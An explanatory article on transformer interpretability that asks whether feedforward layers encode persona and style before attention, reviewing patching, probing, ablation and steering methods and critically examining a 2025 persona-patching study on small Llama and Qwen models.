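# Do feedforward layers in transformers encode persona and style before attention does?

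## What would show that one kind of layer encodes a persona earlier than another?

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is a stack of blocks, 16 in the small model Llama 3.2 1B and 96 in GPT-3, and each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer, often called the MLP or FFN. The attention layer copies information from one token position to another, while the feedforward layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside these models, have long asked which layers hold grammar or facts, and the same question now comes up about persona and style.

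A persona is the character or identity that a prompt or training gives the model to speak as. For example, "You are a good student" assigns a persona. Style is how a text is written rather than what it says. "Would you be so kind as to shut the door?" and "Shut the door" make the same request in different styles. Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude a text expresses, as in "The soup was wonderful." A single word in a prompt can set a persona, such as "good" in the first example, and that word is called the persona token. Style and sentiment usually spread over a whole sentence, so they are harder to locate at a single token.

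Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, reported that early feedforward layers turn the persona token into a richer representation, which attention layers in the middle of the model then use. This puts the feedforward layers first, but "first" can mean several things here, and a transformer's architecture would produce part of this order regardless of what the model had learned.

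### The block and the residual stream

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, $h$. It starts as the embedding $h_0$, a fixed vector for the token (many models also add one for its position). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write what block number $\ell$ does to it in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

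Each layer computes an output from a token's vector and adds it back to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer cancels it. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far, so it makes sense to ask what a single layer contributed.

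An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over positions, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the models discussed here, a causal mask restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions.

The feedforward layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each hidden unit, or neuron, responds to an input pattern (a row of $W_1$) and adds an output vector (a column of $W_2$). Some researchers interpret this arrangement as a key-value memory. The layer applies the same weights at every position, and its only input is the vector $h$ at that position.

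Some models run the attention and feedforward layers of each block side by side, on the same input, instead of one after the other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses one such family, Pythia. Simplified accounts sometimes describe every transformer this way, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does. The arrangement determines when a feedforward layer can first respond to a word elsewhere in the prompt.

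### Four kinds of test

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. If a probe can recover the persona from the vectors at layer 5, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this in small models trained on nested brackets. Probes could recover three variables: nesting depth, distance, and which bracket was the most recent one still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely changed performance, while blocking attention to the most recent open bracket destroyed it.

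How well a probe reads a property at a layer may not match how much that layer affects the output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count well from some final-layer positions that no longer affected the answer, while some middle-layer positions flipped the answer although probes recovered little from them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) also reported probes that scored well above chance on a property distributed as random noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a control task, in which the same probe is trained on random labels, and counting only the accuracy above that baseline.

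Even a well-controlled probe is weak evidence about order, because a probe at the persona token can separate "good" from "bad" using the embedding alone, before any layer has run.

**Activation patching** replaces one activation with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment as two prompts and three forward passes. For example, the clean prompt could be "You are a good student" and the corrupted prompt "You are a bad student", each followed by an exam question that the model answers correctly only after the clean prompt. The first pass runs the clean prompt and stores its activations. The second runs the corrupted prompt as a baseline. The third runs the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one activation with its stored clean value. If the correct answer's logit (the raw score the model assigns to a candidate next token) rises above the baseline, that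 activation carries information that affects the answer.

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original ones are necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two tests are not symmetric. It describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't restore the completion while "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Someone who used only denoising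 would therefore credit a feedforward layer with a behaviour that also depends on attention.

Patching also traces only the differences between the prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a question about which country each leads cannot reveal the parts of the model that register that the answer should be a country. By the same reasoning, a swap between the good and the bad student would miss the parts that make a model take on any persona at all, because they would be equally active for both.

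A positive patching result also needs careful interpretation. Patching finds places where a signal becomes effective, and according to *Weight Patching* (2026), these include places that only route or collect the signal. The result also depends on which token positions are patched. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched one model at the end of the prompt and then at all 34 positions at once. A group of feedforward layers in the middle of the network appeared only when all positions were patched, so two studies could disagree about layers because they patched different tokens.

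**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated prompt. Early layers do many jobs, so zeroing the first feedforward layer would presumably damage the model's handling of English along with its persona, and the drop in performance would not distinguish the two.

The opposite error, in which a component that matters appears not to, is better documented. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late feedforward layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*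 (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that if several components each carry enough of a signal to decide the output, patching any one of them flips the answer, while ablating any one leaves it unchanged. A disagreement between patching and ablation may therefore indicate redundancy rather than a faulty experiment.

**Steering** adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream at a chosen depth while the model generates text. A common choice of $v$ is the average activation on examples with the trait minus the average on examples without it. If the output becomes more extraverted or polite, later layers respond to that direction when it is added at that depth. This does not show that the model normally computes the trait there. Barez and colleagues warn that the intervention can affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not otherwise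 use, and that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another.

### Direct and indirect effects

Changing a component can alter the output directly or through later layers. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect as the change in output when one component takes a new value and everything after it reacts. The direct effect is the change in output when every other component keeps its value from the unmodified run, so the new value can affect the output only by the direct path through the residual stream. Poonia and Jain compute the indirect effect, the part that passes through later layers, by subtracting the direct effect from the total.

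The model predicts its next token from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. A component's direct path stays at its own position, so a component at the persona token, several words or several hundred words before the end, has a direct effect of exactly zero on the answer. It can affect the answer only through at least one attention head. Depth also tends to matter, though not as a rule. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers at the last position had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

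### What "earlier" can mean

Most plots in this literature have layer number along one axis, so "earlier" means a lower number. A claim that layer A comes causally before layer B also requires A's output to reach B's input and change what B does. "Earlier" can also refer to token position, as when "good" comes before "student" in the prompt.

The three orders can differ. Influence in a transformer passes only from lower layers to higher ones, and only from a position to itself or to later positions. Feedforward layer 2 at "student" has a lower layer number than attention layer 9 at "good", but neither can affect the other, because "student" is the later position and layer 9 is the higher layer. An earlier position is not earlier in time either, since a model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. A finding that "feedforward layers come first" should specify a layer, a position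 and a path between the two components, so that readers can tell which order it is about.

### Following one changed word through the prompt

Suppose "good" and "bad" are each a single token, so every other token has the same position in both student prompts. Let $d_\ell^t$ be the difference between the two runs' residual streams at position $t$ after block $\ell$.

Before the first layer, $d_0^t$ is zero at every position except 4, where it equals the embedding of "good" minus the embedding of "bad". It stays zero at "You", "are" and "a" through every layer, because the causal mask lets these positions attend only to themselves and earlier positions, which are identical in the two runs.

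At position 4, the two vectors differ before the first layer, so the first feedforward layer can respond differently to them without relying on attention.

The asymmetry appears at "student", which has the same embedding in both prompts. A feedforward layer applies a fixed function to the vector at its own position, so identical inputs give identical outputs, and no feedforward layer can produce a difference at "student" until attention has introduced one. The first nonzero $d$ there must therefore come from an attention head that drew on position 4. Feedforward layers can then transform or amplify it. The normalisation steps omitted from the equations don't change this, because they also work on one position at a time.

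| Position | Token | Before block 1 | After attention layer 1 | After feedforward layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | You, are, a | identical | identical | identical |
| 4 | good / bad | different | different | different |
| 5 | student | identical | can differ | can differ, but only if attention brought a difference |
| 6 to last | the same in both prompts | identical | can differ | can differ, but only if attention brought a difference |

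The table applies to models that run attention before the feedforward layer in each block. In a parallel model such as Pythia, feedforward layer 1 receives only the token embedding at "student", so the earliest feedforward layer that could respond is in block 2.

A similar result appears when researchers patch the last position of real models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer an emotion label from one text to another by copying the residual stream at the final token. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying it in the early layers had no effect, but from about layer 10 of 16 it usually worked. This shows when the information arrives at the final token, but not what had already happened at the emotional words themselves.

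### What the wiring leaves open

The argument from position weakens the claim that feedforward layers encode persona first. A feedforward layer at the persona token can affect the answer only through a later attention layer, because only attention moves information between positions. An experiment that finds this order at the persona token confirms that the feedforward layer matters, but the order follows from the architecture and so doesn't support the claim.

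The architecture gives feedforward layers no advantage at the persona token either. An attention head can read from its own position, so attention layer 1 also has access to the difference at "good", and in a sequential block it runs before feedforward layer 1. In the temporal-preference study, patching all positions gave very high scores for both kinds of layer at the very bottom of the network. The study attributes these scores to the different words in the two prompts, not to any computation about time in that layer. High first-layer scores in a persona experiment may have the same cause.

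Experiments have to settle which order a trained model uses. Its attention heads might carry the word "good" to later positions immediately, leaving the feedforward layers there to work out what it implies. Or the feedforward layers at "good" might first build up information about capable students, which attention collects much later. There is a little evidence that attention does not move most information between positions very early in ordinary text. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) compared two-word sequences that share the second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", and patched the output of attention layer 1 at that shared word. This closed 6.2% of the gap between the two runs' representations at layer 30. When the two tokens were fragments of a single split word, the same patch closed 50.8%. Only attention can carry the difference from the first token to the second, so most of it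 must reach an ordinary second word through other attention layers.

A sharper experiment would separate the effect of the persona token's embedding from the effect of the feedforward layer's output. In the "bad student" run, it would replace only the output of feedforward layer 1 at position 4 with its value from the "good student" run, leaving the embedding of "bad" unchanged. The reverse test would give later layers the embedding of "good" while keeping the feedforward output at its "bad" value. Path patching, which restricts a patch to chosen connections, makes this possible. If the answer follows the feedforward output in both cases, later layers depend on what that layer added and not on the word's embedding alone. Noising the same output would show whether the model also needs it.

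Even that result would not show that the effect is specific to personas. The same layer might have the same effect on "red" and "blue" in a question about paint, and then the experiment would have shown how transformers process words in general. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* used a comparison to control for this kind of problem, and a persona study needs its own version with word pairs that assign no character to anyone.

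The argument from position depends on swapping a single word. Texts that differ in style usually differ at many tokens, and feedforward layers can process the difference at each one without attention. If fine-tuning has put a persona into the weights, a comparison with the original model uses the same prompt for both, so there is no persona token. If the first block's weights have changed, either kind of layer can give a different output at the first position, and the argument no longer predicts which kind will differ first.

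## Why would feedforward layers hold persona, style or sentiment?

Feedforward layers don't process the persona token before attention does, so the expectation that they hold persona must come from elsewhere. It comes partly from their size, since they contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and mostly from experiments on single neurons. In these experiments, researchers could often describe what a neuron responded to and which words it made more likely. If one neuron responds to text about television and another promotes the names of drinks, others might respond to insults or promote polite words.

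### The layer as a key-value memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the feedforward layer as a sum over its neurons. Without the constant terms, its output for a vector $h$ is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

The key $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, and the value $v_i$ is its output vector. The dot product $k_i \cdot h$ is large when $h$ resembles the key, and $\sigma$ turns it into a coefficient that scales $v_i$. The neural memory, an older network component, works almost the same way, except that its coefficients always sum to one. The coefficients in a feedforward layer have no such constraint, so hundreds of neurons can be active together.

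A toy layer with two neurons shows the arithmetic. Suppose $h$ has three numbers. The first is high when the text so far contains an insult, and the second when it contains thanks. The third raises the logit of "idiot" and lowers the logit of "friend" by the same amount. Let $\sigma$ replace negative numbers with zero.

- Neuron 1 has key $(1, 0, 0)$ and value $(0, 0, 0.5)$, so it responds to insults and promotes the rude word.
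- Neuron 2 has key $(0, 1, 0)$ and value $(0, 0, -0.5)$, so it responds to thanks and promotes the friendly word.

After an insulting sentence, $h$ might be $(3, -1, 0)$. Neuron 1 gets the coefficient 3 and neuron 2 gets 0, so the layer adds $3 \times (0, 0, 0.5) = (0, 0, 1.5)$. The logit of "idiot" is now 1.5 and that of "friend" is −1.5. If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, the probability of "idiot" would rise from 50% to 95%.

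| Text so far | $h$ | Neuron 1 coefficient | Neuron 2 coefficient | Change to third number | Probability of "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | (3, −1, 0) | 3 | 0 | +1.5 | 95% |
| Thanks | (−1, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 12% |
| An insult, with neuron 2 forced to 3 | (3, −1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |

The toy takes the first number in $h$ as given. If the insult came several words earlier, attention must have supplied it.

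To find out what real keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons, 10 from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They ran the model on every sentence in its training data, first on the opening word alone, then on the first two words, and so on. For each neuron, they kept the 25 fragments that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

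The students also labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responded to passages about television shows. Deleting the last word of a fragment also changed the activation less in the upper layers. These results suggest that an early neuron could easily respond to the word "good" in a persona prompt, but a neuron that responds to the tone of a paragraph would more likely be in a higher layer, after attention has combined many words.

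The evidence about values is much weaker for early layers, which are the layers the persona claim concerns. The researchers multiplied each output vector by the model's output word matrix, which gives every word a score, and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the text fragment that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Early layers may write their output in a form that later layers can use but that does not yet correspond to words.

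### Output vectors that promote concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) later used a looser test in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They checked whether the 30 highest-scoring words of each output vector shared a theme. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, annotators assigned 37% of the top words to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Themed vectors appeared at every depth, including the early layers.

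They then used such vectors to change a model's tone. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they searched for output vectors with top words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", and picked ten by hand in under five minutes. They fixed the coefficients of those ten neurons at 3, as in the last row of the toy table, and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. They scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API, an automated scorer, and measured side effects with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well.

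| Intervention | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons whose top words the scorer rated non-toxic | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Lowering words that a request for toxic text makes likelier | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Banning a list of words | 46.9% | not reported |

The ten hand-picked neurons worked best but raised perplexity the most. Neurons that merely promoted harmless words had little effect, so the themes of safety and courtesy mattered. The hand-picked neurons are in layers 14 to 23, in the upper half of the network. This steering experiment therefore supports the idea that late feedforward layers can express a tone, but it doesn't show whether early ones encode it first.

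Real models also contain counterparts of the toy insult neuron. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched GPT-2 medium for feedforward output vectors pointing in the same direction as the probe. The seven they list are in layers 12 to 19 of 24. One promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes swear words. Subtracting the swearing vector from the residual stream at the last layer cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. The search covered only feedforward layers, so it could not have found an attention head with the same effect. Lee and colleagues also compared feedforward layers with attention by tracking the probability of the swear word through the network on 295 prompts that led the model to swear. The steps that raised it most were all feedforward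 layers.

### Early enrichment

The case for early feedforward layers rests on research into how models recall facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They describe three steps:

1. Early feedforward layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token.
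2. The last position of the prompt receives information about the relation, here ownership.
3. Attention heads at the last position use the relation to pull the right attribute out of the subject's vector.

To measure the first step, the researchers converted the subject's vector into words at each layer and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of a 48-layer GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the network to nearly 50%. They then set the outputs of ten consecutive feedforward or attention layers to zero at the subject's token and measured the share again at layer 40. Zeroing early feedforward layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

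The persona claim applies the same idea to the word "good". The analogy is appealing because the associations of "Iron Man" involve meaning, not just spelling. But every later layer depends on the output of the first few, so zeroing ten early layers may also have stopped later ones from adding associations. "Early" is also less precise in a 48-layer model, where ten layers are about a fifth of the network, than in the 16-layer model that Poonia and Jain mainly used.

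Poonia and Jain cite a study of arithmetic as support for the same idea. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched single layers at single tokens while models answered questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" In the 28-layer GPT-J, the first feedforward layer had a large effect at the number tokens. Attention layers 11 to 18 and feedforward layers around layer 20 had a large effect at the last position.

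In a control experiment, Stolfo and colleagues swapped in a question with different numbers but the same answer, such as 14 plus 18 for 25 plus 7. The first feedforward layer still had a large effect, and so did attention. The effect of the feedforward layers around layer 20 fell sharply, which suggests they produce the answer. So in arithmetic, feedforward layers act both before and after attention, and the calculation seems to happen after it.

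Stolfo and colleagues say the early effect is expected, because the first feedforward layer probably affects how the model represents any token that differs between the prompts. *Copy Suppression* (2023) treats the first feedforward layer of GPT-2 Small as an extension of the token embedding. It defines an "effective embedding" that includes the layer's output, calculated with attention switched off so that it depends only on the token. When the researchers deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first feedforward layer, the model's average prediction error fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

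In GPT-2 Small, later layers can identify the current word from the first feedforward layer's output. This model may be a special case, since it uses the same matrix to read words in and to predict them. If persona models work similarly, patching the first feedforward layer at "good" would change the answer even if the layer only re-encoded the word. The enrichment idea also requires the layer to add associations that the embedding lacked.

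Early enrichment by feedforward layers also doesn't hold for every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several and found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more to factual recall at the last subject token than feedforward layers did. One of the three models Poonia and Jain tested is from the Qwen family.

### Form below, meaning above

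The persona claim conflicts with an older view that low layers handle the form of language and higher layers its meaning. Poonia and Jain attribute that view to Belinkov and colleagues (2017), who studied translation models, Peters and colleagues (2018), and Jawahar and colleagues (2019), who studied BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. The shallow and semantic neurons in the 2020 key-value study also fit this view, as its authors noted.

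Poonia and Jain argue that their experiment contradicts the view that early layers process grammar but not meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "You are a good student" leaves the grammar unchanged, so they reason that an early layer whose output changes the answer must be processing meaning. They suggest that earlier studies missed this because the effect is subtle.

Besides grammar and meaning, an early layer could encode the identity of the word, a possibility the argument leaves out. The layer-1 neuron that responds to text ending in "substitutes" counts as shallow, and so would one that responds to text ending in "good". Patching the "good" neuron's output could still change the answer, because later layers might use the word's identity to compute what it implies. A better test would check whether the early layer's outputs for "sharp" and "good" are closer together than the two words'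 embeddings. If they were, the layer would have added semantic information. The factual-recall results are better evidence against the older view because those experiments measure associations directly.

The older view also has problems. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that one influential study placed facts in the upper layers and another in the middle layers. To them, this suggests that layer number may be a poor way to explain where different kinds of information are located.

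### Speaker properties in speech models

Speech closely parallels style because a recording carries both what someone says and how their voice sounds. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for feedforward neurons tied to speech sounds, pitch and the speaker's gender. They counted a neuron as active when it ranked in the top 1% for a short slice of audio. They counted it as "female" if it was active more often than chance for at least 80% of speech sounds when women spoke them, but did not meet that standard for men.

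They then erased the output vectors of these neurons in a model trained to identify speakers, which raised the error rate mostly for the group the neurons respond to. Erasing the female neurons raised it by 18.58 points for women and 4.1 for men. Erasing the male neurons raised it by 22.43 points for men and 2.24 for women.

The manner of speaking also seemed to appear before the content. Gender and pitch stood out most in the first two layers and the last one, while speech sounds were clearest in layer 8. Pitch is audible in almost any short stretch of a vowel, so the first layers can respond to it without combining distant parts of the recording. A sarcastic or formal tone in writing often depends on how words go together, so it may not appear as early. Lin and colleagues searched only feedforward layers, so their result does not show that attention plays a smaller part.

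### Whether a readable neuron makes the layer a store

Researchers often say that feedforward layers "store" knowledge, and they can easily extend the word to traits such as politeness. A set of neurons that stores politeness in any useful sense should affect it in all its forms and account for most of it. Being interpretable is a much weaker requirement for a neuron, and many neurons do not meet it.

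Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared feedforward neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers train these autoencoders, which are separate networks, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, hoping that each feature will have one clear meaning. In one benchmark, a language model describes when a neuron or feature is active and then predicts its activity on new text. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, autoencoder features scored 0.782 and plain neurons 0.710. Neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.679, so most of the neurons' score does not depend on what the model has learned.

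One of the researchers judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which, using the ten texts that activated each most. The researcher found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. The title's "nearly as interpretable" is accurate, but neither group was very interpretable on this test. Annotators in the 2020 study found a pattern for every neuron, but they were working with a different model, and a pattern needed to appear in only three of 25 fragments.

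Early layers are probably the hardest to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found that many early neurons respond to many unrelated word sequences, and that the model represents a feature by combining such neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons, and it appeared to be much more common in the first quarter of the feedforward layers than in the rest. Neurons that seemed dedicated to a single broad context, such as Python code, were mostly in the middle layers. An early representation of a persona such as "good student" would therefore probably be spread across many neurons, with none dedicated to it.

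Even a neuron with a clear interpretation may capture only a pattern of wording. Niu and colleagues applied a method for locating facts in neurons to grammar. In BERT, they traced the singular "this" and "that" to one neuron and the plural "these" and "those" to another, about as well as the method locates facts. They also tested methods for editing facts. An edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada should also make Rome the model's answer for Canada's capital, and an edit about toothache should also apply to "tooth pain". The edits often failed these tests. Niu and colleagues conclude that feedforward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

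The same doubt applies to style. A neuron that promotes "please" and "thanks" might not affect the indirect phrasing that makes "Would you be so kind as to shut the door?" polite. The toxicity experiment cannot settle this, because promoting words like "thanks" could lower the score just by making swear words less likely.

Readable neurons can also account for only a small part of a behaviour. After Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium to prefer non-toxic text, its toxicity score fell to 0.208. The toxic output vectors had barely changed, but the model activated them less. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested how much of the reduction this explains. It took several models before such training and gave their toxic neurons the activations they have afterwards. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

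Finally, attention layers also have weights that can contain associations. In the factual-recall study, attention produced the correct attribute at the last position in 68.2% of prompts, and feedforward layers did so in 31.3%. Geva and colleagues found that, among the heads responsible in GPT-2, a head's weights linked the subject to the attribute in 30.2% of cases. These links were spread over about 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers. So even for facts, where the case for feedforward storage is strongest, attention weights hold some of the associations.

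## What did the 2025 persona-patching experiment find?

Poonia and Jain published their experiment in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They asked small chat models multiple-choice questions under different one-word personas and picked questions where changing the word turned a right answer into a wrong one. Then they patched one layer at a time to see which could restore the right answer. The first three feedforward layers and three attention layers in the middle of the network restored it best.

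### The personas and the questions

Each persona was a single-token word in front of "student", as in "You are a good student." This sentence was the system prompt, the instruction a chat model receives before the user's message. The sixteen words fell into four groups.

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| Racial | Asian, Indian, African, British |
| Colour | White, Black, Brown, Yellow |
| Positive | good, intelligent, bright, sharp |
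| Negative | bad, dull, stupid, dumb |

The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant."

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the model's next token was its answer. The main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Poonia and Jain repeated the layer patching with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which have 28 layers each, but did not repeat the work on individual attention heads.

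The experiment covered ten pairs of personas. Some pairs were opposites (good and bad), some were near-synonyms (good and sharp, dumb and bad), and some followed stereotypes (Asian and Yellow, Indian and Brown). Two compared the helpful assistant with a student. For each pair, the experiment used only the questions that the model answered correctly with the first persona and incorrectly with the second. For the good and bad students, that left 272 questions out of 14,042. The study's text gives the total as 14,024, but each pair's counts add up to 14,042. Every patch was a denoising patch, which copied activations from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one.

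### How they scored a patch

The main score is the relative logit difference:

$$\Delta_r = \big[\,l_{\text{correct}}(P) - l_{\text{correct}}(C)\,\big] - \big[\,\mu(P) - \mu(C)\,\big]$$

$P$ is the patched run and $C$ the corrupted run. $l_{\text{correct}}$ is the logit of the correct answer, and $\mu$ is the mean logit of the four options. Subtracting the change in the mean raises the score of a patch that helps the correct answer by lowering the other logits. Poonia and Jain also counted how often a patch gave the correct answer the highest logit of the four.

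Suppose the correct answer is B, and the corrupted run narrowly prefers A. The logits below are invented.

| Run | A | B | C | D | Mean | $\Delta_r$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | | A |
| Patch raises B | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | B |
| Patch lowers A, C and D | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3 | B |
| Patch raises all four | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | A |
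| Patch lowers only C and D | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2 | A |

With four options, the score always equals three quarters of the change in the gap between the correct logit and the average wrong one. The last row shows a weakness of this score, since the patch scores 0.2 although B is no closer to overtaking A. The second measure would catch this case, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures like it can miss components that contribute without changing the answer, and can attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to change it. It therefore helps that the study used both measures.

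Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch can look helpful just by damaging the model. In the corrupted run, a wrong answer has a higher logit than the right one, so any patch that pulls the logits together narrows that gap. $\Delta_r$ is fairly robust to this error. If a patch moved all four logits in the first row halfway to their mean, B would be closer to A, but its score would be −0.25, because B started above the mean.

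### Which layers restored the answer

When Poonia and Jain patched a layer's output at every token position in Llama 3.2 1B, feedforward layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had consistently larger effects than the other layers across all ten pairs. Results were similar in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen, except that Qwen's feedforward layer 18 and attention layer 1 also had large effects. Poonia and Jain left those two layers for future work and said their main observations apply to all three models.

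The researchers suspected that the early feedforward effect came from the persona token, so they patched the feedforward layers at that token alone. Patching layer 1 there had nearly as much effect as patching it at every position. The effect faded quickly after layer 1, and patching later layers had little or no effect.

This result is narrower than the claim that early feedforward layers build the persona. Layers 2 and 3 had large effects when patched at every position but apparently much smaller ones at the persona token, so most of their effect probably comes from later positions, such as "student" or the question. When two prompts differ only in the persona word, the activations at those later positions are identical until attention brings in information about that word. Poonia and Jain don't draw this inference, but if it is right, layers 2 and 3 would mostly be processing information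 that attention had already delivered, and only layer 1 would fit the paper's account of feedforward layers acting before attention moves the persona.

The experiment measured a feedforward layer's direct effect by replacing its output only in the final sum from which the model predicts its answer. Only feedforward layers near the end of the network had a direct effect. The path from persona to answer therefore seems to have at least three stages: the first feedforward layer, the middle attention layers and the late feedforward layers. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar sequence in their arithmetic experiments.

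### The attention heads

Poonia and Jain then patched each of Llama 3.2 1B's 512 attention heads separately. Eight stood out for raising the correct answer's score and four for lowering it. Using five questions per subject, they measured how strongly each of these twelve heads attended to the persona token, weighting the attention by the size of the information the head would copy. They then compared the result for each persona word with the average over all persona words.

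| Layer and head | Effect of patching on the correct answer | Words that received more attention |
|---|---|---|
| 9.25 | raises | racial; also negative, from positions near the end |
| 10.25 | raises | racial |
| 11.26, 13.14 | raises | racial; colour, less consistently |
| 13.3 | lowers | racial; colour, less consistently |
| 13.16 | lowers | colour |
| 15.25 | raises | positive and negative, from early positions |
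| 11.25, 11.27, 12.9 | raises | no group reported |
| 12.11, 15.26 | lowers | no group reported |

Five heads attended more to racial words, but patching one of them, head 13.3, lowered the correct answer's score. Attending more to racial words therefore does not determine whether patching a head raises or lowers that score.

It is also unclear whether these heads respond to race. In the study's list of personas, all the racial and colour words are capitalised, and all the positive and negative words are in lower case. If the prompts followed that list, a head that responds to capitalised words would look much like a head that responds to race. Poonia and Jain don't discuss this possibility. Adding capitalised words that describe no racial group, such as "Monday", would test it.

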